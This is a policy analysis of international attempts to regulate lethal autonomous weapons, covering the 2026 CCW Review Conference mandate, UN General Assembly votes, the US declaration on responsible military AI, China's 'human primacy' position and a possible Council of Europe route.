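
### The Red Cross and its two prohibitions

The ICRC wants more than a restatement of existing law. It seeks a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot predict and a ban on weapons that target people. The July draft largely contained the first ban but not the second.

In its working paper, the ICRC therefore proposed a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit allowing only targets that are military by nature. It cited the December draft as a precedent, although that draft used the looser phrase "military objects", which a government might stretch to include a civilian truck its enemy had borrowed.

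The ICRC gave two other reasons for the ban on targeting people, besides the difficulty of recognising surrender. Once such weapons exist, police and border forces may use them, even though human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals may also get hold of them. Both reasons would apply even if the software became excellent at recognising combatants on a battlefield.

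Under the ban, a commander facing a mass infantry assault would lose only weapons that select and shoot people without human approval. A sentry gun that needs a person's approval for every shot would remain legal because it isn't an autonomous weapon, and a drone could still attack a tank with its crew inside. The commander could object that the banned weapons are a useful defence, but the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using them would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

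The September report left the ICRC further from its goal. If Brazil's description is right, delegates weakened the prohibition the ICRC already had and did not add the other one it wanted.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate" in five days

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the group's draft, including 66 of the 128 CCW members. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the count at 98 by the middle of the conference. That figure overstates firm support because it also includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

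On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda. The fullest account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty and relied partly on delegates talking in the corridors. The wording weakened step by step:

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
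| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Still disputed | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate | An instrument |

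A clear majority supported the first version, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark text that somebody rejects. They were also arguing over whether a protocol should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

Nobody seemed sure what Friday's "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. During the night the majority gave up the binding protocol, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contains neither.

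JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether to adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and they will again need consensus.

### How much does the verb matter?

A mandate to "elaborate" an "instrument" can still lead to a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's members told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind, and within a year they had a binding protocol. The General Assembly used "elaborate" in 2019 when it set up a committee to write a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted in 2024. A mandate to "negotiate" does not guarantee a treaty, however. The CCW's members agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2007, and the talks collapsed four years later.

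The important difference from the cybercrime talks is that the new Geneva mandate does not name a convention as the goal, and a state that dislikes the draft in 2028 can accept it as a voluntary framework or reject it altogether. Russia fought over the wording until half past three in the morning and kept out any commitment to a result that would bind it.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant step forward". The mandate has moved from "elements of an instrument" to the instrument itself. For the first time, the group also starts with an agreed description of the weapons and agreed text on human judgement. Switzerland argued, correctly, that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In September, Human Rights Watch had thought that even the weakened report was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

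The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay prohibitions on weapons that target people. Elke Schwarz, the political theorist who doubts that anyone can control very fast weapons, told Løvold the result was a "damp squib". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letters, called it an empty agreement that would drag out discussions for years.

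The critics have the better case on the two points they care about most. States have set no date by which any rule must take effect, and neither Russia nor the United States has accepted a binding rule. Thöni's "step forward" is real, but it only gives the group permission to draft text. If the draft from the group's next meetings again requires weapons to be predictable and limits their ability to change their missions, the September cuts will have been only a setback. If those measures stay out, two more years of work may produce only a longer list of duties that states already have.

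### Consensus or a treaty without the major powers

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to seek a treaty elsewhere. A group of like-minded governments could write strict rules without Russian or American consent, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The case for staying in Geneva is that the CCW includes the countries most likely to build and use these weapons. South Africa wants a binding treaty but warned in September against moving the talks.

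Consensus matters less than this argument implies, because a new CCW protocol binds only the states that ratify it, even if all 128 members have adopted it. The United States accepted the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 but did not ratify it until 2009. Still, a government that helped write a rule finds it harder to dismiss as someone else's, and its armed forces may follow the rule before ratification.

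A separate treaty also has an effect beyond its members. If enough countries refuse to buy, sell or host a weapon, its makers lose customers, and allies of the treaty's members may find the weapon awkward to use in joint operations. The landmine treaty worked partly in this way. But members may leave if their rivals never joined. ThePrint noted that In den Bosch's talks took place just after several European states had withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia.

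The choice depends on how many autonomous weapons belong to powers outside a strict treaty, and on how likely states are to adopt and ratify a weaker protocol that covers everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the outsiders own 80% of the weapons and that unlawful strikes are spread evenly across all of them. A treaty that prevents nine in ten unlawful strikes by its members would then prevent 18% of the total. A protocol that prevents a quarter of all unlawful strikes would be the better choice only if its chance of being adopted and ratified were above 72%, and the record since 2013 does not justify such a high estimate. If the outsiders owned 95% of the weapons, the treaty would prevent only 4.5% of unlawful strikes, and the protocol would be the better choice if its chance were above 18%.

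States could try both routes, although the calculation treats them as alternatives. The history of cluster munitions suggests that trying both is difficult. After a group of states agreed on a strict ban in 2008, the United States and other large users backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have removed some of their older stocks. About fifty states, most of them supporters of the ban, rejected the protocol in 2011 because it would have legitimised weapons they had just outlawed. Their objection was principled, but the rejection left the large users with no new treaty limits.

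Panama raised an intermediate option under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. That takes 65 states, and in August the campaign had counted 66 as ready to negotiate on the draft. The conference would probably still have to adopt its protocol by consensus, so Russia could block the result. But Russia could no longer stop the others from negotiating, and they would have a finished text that they could sign among themselves.

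## Votes and declarations outside the Geneva talks

States that want to negotiate despite Russia's objections could also use the United Nations General Assembly. No country has a veto there, and the members include more than sixty states that do not belong to the CCW. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, the Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3.

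The UN General Assembly has so far passed only resolutions on autonomous weapons. These express an opinion but are not binding, because only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions, as Computer Weekly explained. Each text goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee (yes, no, abstain) | Full Assembly (yes, no, abstain) | Main request |
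|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the Geneva draft, with a view to negotiations |

In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth text, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

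The yes totals vary mainly with attendance. The first resolution lost twelve yes votes between the committee and the full Assembly, which voted three days before Christmas with ten fewer states taking part. The second gained five, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists the new yes votes as Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Between 90% and 93% of the states taking part voted yes in each of the six votes in the table.

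The list of countries voting against has changed more than the level of support. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. Israel abstained in 2023, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), and voted against in 2025. North Korea switched from abstaining to voting against in 2024. India voted against the first resolution but not the next two. Russia voted against all three.

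The Assembly could probably start treaty negotiations now, but two of the most important military powers would oppose them. The result would likely resemble the Arms Trade Treaty. It is in force and more than a hundred states have joined, but Russia never signed it and the United States signed but never ratified it.

### What New York adds to the debate

The Geneva talks focus mostly on whether a weapon can comply with humanitarian law. A drone that attacked only enemy soldiers and recognised every surrender would comply, even if it made wars easier to start. The General Assembly treats that effect as a problem in itself. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the third resolution's concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

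The Assembly also discusses ethics separately from law. After the first committee vote, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be "in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Delegates also heard that an algorithm might determine what is legal but never what is ethical. If that is right, better software does not remove the ethical objection. But the word "full" makes Egypt's rule easy to satisfy. The program that reportedly ranked people in Gaza would satisfy it, because an officer approved each name.

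In 2024 the Assembly set up informal talks on these questions, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called a new forum. The talks took place in New York in 2025 and were open to campaign groups as well as governments. The Assembly has nevertheless kept deferring to Geneva. The chair of the Geneva group briefed the New York talks on his mandate, and the resolution that followed asked his group to finish its draft. This deference was reasonable while Geneva might still have produced a treaty mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the Review Conference left open whether future rules will be binding, which makes the deference harder to defend now.

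### Two resolutions that go beyond autonomous weapons

The First Committee approved two other texts on AI on 6 November 2025. One, which passed by 166 votes to 5, covers military AI in general, so it includes software that recommends targets. The other covers nuclear weapons command systems. The two most important opponents were the United States and Russia (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

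The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the nuclear text's unusually direct demand that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems". The full Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among those against.

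France, Britain and the United States opposed the resolution even though they had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than that promise because it also covers decision-support software in the command system, such as a program that filters satellite data and warns of incoming missiles, even if a president makes the final choice. The resolutions on autonomous weapons do not cover such software.

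Only 69% of the states taking part voted for it. This may mean that governments resist rules about advice more than rules about firing, but the evidence is weak because the text also refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers and their allies often reject texts that do.

### Human control as good practice

The United States has instead asked governments to promise to manage military AI well. It presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By the end of 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not.

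The declaration asks that military AI be used within "a responsible human chain of command and control". It says governments should review new weapons for legality, test systems thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. They should also train users to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias. The November version dropped the February version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

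The Netherlands and South Korea began a parallel series of summits on responsible military AI, each of which produced its own document.

| Summit | What its document says about people | Support | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | People remain responsible and accountable | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited; Israel, which attended |
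| Seoul, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgement and control over the use of force | About 60 states | China |
| A Coruña, 2026 | People are responsible for AI-powered weapons, within clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

None of these documents is binding, so the fall in support at A Coruña is a bad sign. A government that will not endorse a voluntary list of good practices is unlikely to accept a treaty soon. China's record also shows that a broad statement about responsibility is easier to sign than one that mentions control over force, although other disagreements may have influenced its decision in Seoul.

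Good practice covers staff officers as well as weapons, which gives it one clear advantage over the Geneva approach. The State Department's explanation of the declaration expressly includes decision-support systems. Its advice on training and senior oversight is relevant to the overreliance on Maven and the staff cuts reported before the Minab school strike.

But the United States wrote that advice three years before the strike. Nobody could accuse it of a breach, because states that endorse the declaration take on no legal duty and no one checks what they do. The framing also leaves out whether some weapons should exist at all, a question that matters a great deal to treaty supporters. A well-tested machine for hunting people would be consistent with every measure in the declaration if it had trained operators and a working off switch.

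### China's "human primacy"

China describes the proper relationship between people and military AI as "human primacy". Its defence ministry used the phrase on 11 March 2026, when a reporter asked about the Pentagon's demand that AI companies lift their limits on military use. The spokesperson, Jiang Bin, warned against letting algorithms determine life and death and said that the dystopia of the American film *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

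China's Ministry of National Defense's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* gives the answer in Chinese and English. The Chinese text says that military AI should be 由人主导, "led by people". The English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), an English report by the state news agency, keeps the sentence about control but omits the film.

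This may just be careless editing, but the two phrases require different things. A general who sets the aims of a campaign leads it, even if machines choose every target, whereas controlling a weapon requires being able to affect what it does.

In September 2026, Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, also warned the UN of a "Terminator" scenario, according to Heute's *Meinl-Reisinger warnt bei UN vor "Terminator"-Szenario* (2026). Countries with very different policies evidently use the comparison, since Austria is campaigning for a binding treaty and China has committed itself to nothing. The comparison also draws attention to machines that nobody commands, whereas commanders wanted and used the output of the software blamed for harm in Gaza and Iran.

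A more precise statement of China's position is a working paper it submitted in Geneva in 2022, which described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features:

- They are lethal.
- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and injure regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- They can learn and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

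On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, and almost no weapon does. Adding an off switch would be enough to make a weapon fall outside the definition. The fourth feature describes an indiscriminate weapon, which is already illegal and which few armies would want, since it might attack its owners. A ban on this category would require China to give up practically nothing.

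The paper was stricter about "acceptable" weapons, which must always remain under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time. A radar-hunting drone that nobody can suspend is therefore not "acceptable", but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it distinguishes radars from other objects. China did not explain what should happen to the many weapons that fit neither category. If it proposed to restrict them as well, its position would be close to that of many treaty supporters.

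China is building the kind of equipment it warns about. It displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and four-legged robots at its military parade in September 2025. The same year, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a planning system based on the language model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work.

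None of this breaks China's stated policy, because a person could still choose the final plan and launch the aircraft. But an officer who spent one minute on each of those 10,000 scenarios would need almost seven days without sleep. In practice the officer would read only the few that the program ranked highest, and it is unclear what "primacy" would then mean. Jiang's objection to AI that "excessively" affects war decisions applies to such a system, if China is willing to apply it to its own forces. The American position has the same weakness, because each government judges for itself whether its people have enough control.

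### Appeals from the UN, the Red Cross and the Vatican

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric first jointly called for a binding treaty in October 2023 and asked states to conclude it by 2026. Guterres later told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. When the UN and the ICRC renewed their call in August 2026, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

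*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres sent a video message to the Review Conference in November asking for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By the end of that week, Russia had kept those words out of the final text. The 2026 deadline will therefore pass without a treaty, and moral authority has not been enough to persuade the states that object.

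A moral argument is still useful because, unlike a technical one, it does not depend on the error rate. Someone who objects to a machine choosing whom to kill will object just as much if it chooses correctly. But Guterres's usual demand, that people keep authority over life-and-death decisions, does little to specify how they should use it, and an officer who approves a name after twenty seconds still has that authority.

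Spoljaric put the principle more broadly in a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, published by the ICRC (2026). She argued that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. "Technology" and "method" can include a targeting program and the office routine around it.

Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That rule applies only if the machine makes the choice, and a commander can always point to the officer who signed off. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, wrote of a growing tendency among political and military leaders to shirk responsibility as they hand decisions about life and death to machines. His criticism applies even when an officer has signed off on every decision, because leaders can still shirk responsibility. It offers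 no test for when they have done so, and a court could not use it, but it describes the accusations about Gaza better than most of the diplomatic texts do.

### A European alternative based on the right to life

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is a possible regional route to regulation. In January 2023 a committee of its parliamentary assembly published *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report by the Swiss politician Damien Cottier (2023). Cottier called human control "the crucial point" and proposed two tiers of rules. States would recognise that weapons which select and kill without meaningful human control are already illegal, and would regulate partly autonomous ones, eventually by treaty.

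The report divides control into three stages. Engineers exercise it when they design a weapon, commanders when they activate it for a particular purpose, and operators when they intervene, if necessary, during the attack. The scheme is sensible because a failure at one stage may require more control at the next.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is less successful. Cottier quotes the ICRC's definition but then excludes "automatic" systems whose behaviour is totally predictable, an exception the ICRC does not make. He also excludes remotely controlled drones on the grounds that a person always chooses the target or decides to use lethal force. This was the usual view in 2023, but it assumes that the person's formal choice is a real one.

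The human rights law behind the report could apply more widely than the report's definition. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and Cottier concludes that states must define by law the limited circumstances in which they may use these weapons. The European Court of Human Rights also examines how officials planned an operation. In 1995 it ruled on the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar by British soldiers, who had been wrongly told that the suspects could detonate a car bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this and did not fault them for firing. But it found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life because of how the authorities organised the operation, including their failure to allow for errors in the intelligence.

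The same reasoning would apply to a strike based on a program's mistaken recommendation. A court could accept that the officer believed the recommendation and still hold the state responsible for the old data, missing checks and time pressure. It would not have to decide whether the weapon was autonomous. The main difficulty is that the Gibraltar case concerned a peacetime security operation, and states have strongly contested how far the convention applies to combat abroad. The United States, Israel and China are not parties to the convention, and Russia ceased to be one in 2022.

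Cottier preferred a treaty under the CCW. If efforts to agree one had no prospect of success, the draft resolution invited European governments to consider starting work within the Council of Europe. Somebody may well propose this after the Geneva outcome of November 2026. The Council's statute is an obstacle because it excludes matters of national defence, as does the Council's 2024 convention on AI. Rules for police weapons would be easier to justify there, and Cottier recommended a separate report on them.
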